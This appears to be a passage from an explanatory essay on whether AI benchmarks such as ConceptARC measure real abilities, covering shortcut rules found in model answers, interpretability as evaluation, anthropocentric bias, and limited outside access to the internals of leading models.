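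With text input and the ability to run code, OpenAI's o3 got 75.6 percent of the grids right, compared with 73 percent for people. About 27 percent of o3's correct grids came with an unintended or wrong rule. The share was about the same for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 19 percent for Claude and 7 percent for people. This gap between models and people is probably real, but its size is uncertain because the researchers couldn't classify about 19 percent of the human rules, and because people saw pictures and so had no color codes to exploit.

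Scores could also understate what a model had worked out. When o3 received the puzzles as images, it stated the intended rule for 40.0 percent of them but produced the correct grid for only 29.2 percent. Models often misjudged the size of the grid.

The rule a model states does not prove how it reached its answer. Beger and colleagues found that the grid followed the stated rule in over 90 percent of the cases they checked, but a model could have found the grid some other way and then written a rule to fit it. The rules also varied across three runs, with o3, Claude and Gemini each receiving the same classification all three times on only about 55 percent of eligible puzzles. Mitchell accepts that such rules are "only a first approximation" to an explanation. This method, like the expert judging of written solutions to exam problems, depends on what the model writes down.

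### Who decides which mechanism counts

Evidence from inside a model also needs interpretation, and explanations based on it can have the same shortcut problem as benchmarks. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) imagine a translation model trained on text in which every doctor is male and every man is a doctor. One of its neurons becomes active whenever the model chooses a masculine word in Spanish. The neuron could represent "doctor", which would mean the model is biased, or "male", which would not. Both interpretations fit the training data, so researchers have to test new cases, such as a man who isn't a doctor.

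Lee and colleagues want claims about a model's mechanisms to be falsifiable, reproducible and able to predict new failures. They judge that none of four common families of methods meets all three standards. They rate probing as reproducible but only "maybe" falsifiable or predictive. They also argue that tests that don't look inside a model often can't settle what it understands, and cite Srikanth and Rudinger as an example. But Srikanth and Rudinger made their case by editing premises, without access to the model's internals.

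Kalaitzidis (2026) argues in *The Evaluation Trap* that every benchmark rests on a theory of the ability it tests, and that once developers optimize for the score, the field comes to define the ability as whatever the benchmark measures. He proposes that designers state the ability they claim to test, spell out the theory behind it, work out what mechanism that theory requires, and check whether a system could pass using a substitute for that mechanism, in which case the benchmark fails.

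No fixed set of questions could meet this standard if it is taken literally, because a large enough table of stored answers can pass any such set. The philosopher Ned Block described a machine that works this way in 1981. The standard is more useful as a reason to add conditions under which the likely substitutes fail. For example, if a system supposedly learns from feedback, Kalaitzidis would disrupt the feedback and see whether learning suffers. He has not yet shown by experiment that benchmarks designed this way work better, but he says the framework should be rejected if ordinary benchmarks predict behavior in new conditions just as well.

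Both proposals require someone to decide which mechanism is the right one, and people will tend to choose the human one. Millière and Rathkopf (2026), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, call this bias "mechanistic chauvinism", the assumption that a model lacks real competence if it solves a problem differently from a person. An earlier version of the article (2024) uses addition as an example. A model that has memorized a giant table of sums can't add, because it fails on any sum outside the table, but a model that has learned a general method can, even if no human uses that method. They argue that comparing models with people is a sensible starting point, but that models shouldn't be required to use human methods.

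Whether a ConceptARC rule survives changes to arbitrary details, such as the color codes, is a better test than whether it sounds human. Claude's rule about the second smallest number is a shortcut because it would break if the designers swapped the codes. A rule about rows and cells instead of objects might survive every such change, in which case there would be little reason to count it against the model. Beger and colleagues report preliminary signs that models are overfitted to the standard codes on ARC itself, which is more damaging than unusual wording.

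In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) found a similar mismatch inside models. They generated 1,600 new puzzles for the same 16 concepts and examined how models represented them. The models' activations grouped the puzzles mainly by operation, such as recoloring or moving an object, rather than by the designers' concepts. This evidence is correlational, and grouping puzzles by operation isn't a mistake, so the models' scores are a clearer sign of weakness. The best model got 63.5 percent of individual test grids right, but every model solved all ten grids for fewer than 24 percent of the puzzles.

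Failures also need careful interpretation. Mitchell and Martha Lewis gave GPT models letter puzzles in a shuffled alphabet and argued that the drop in scores was evidence against a general ability to reason by analogy. The researchers who had reported that ability replied that the new puzzles required counting, which the models did badly without tools. Millière and Rathkopf think examining a model's internals could in principle settle such disputes. They cite a network trained on a form of addition, which had already learned a general method while leftover memorized answers were still lowering its score.

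### Whether this works on the leading models

Probes and interventions require access to a model's activations, which outside researchers don't have when they can use a commercial model only through its maker's interface. Habibi and colleagues used a network thousands of times smaller than current leading models. The largest model in the *Mirage Probes* results has 32 billion parameters, and Mondorf and colleagues tested only models with published weights. Beger and colleagues studied leading commercial models of their time, but only through the models' written output.

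In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note that by mid-2024 researchers could extract interpretable features even from models with billions of parameters. They also warn that as models grow, people's understanding of how they work may fall further behind what they can do.

Habibi and colleagues want future benchmarks to require "mechanism certification" alongside accuracy. Their checks suit tasks with one known procedure, such as looking up a name in a schema, and they accept that such checks become hard to write for more complex tasks. For closed models, the developer would have to run the checks or give outsiders access to the model. Control experiments like Pfungst's don't need this access, so for now they are the more practical way to study how the leading models reach their answers.
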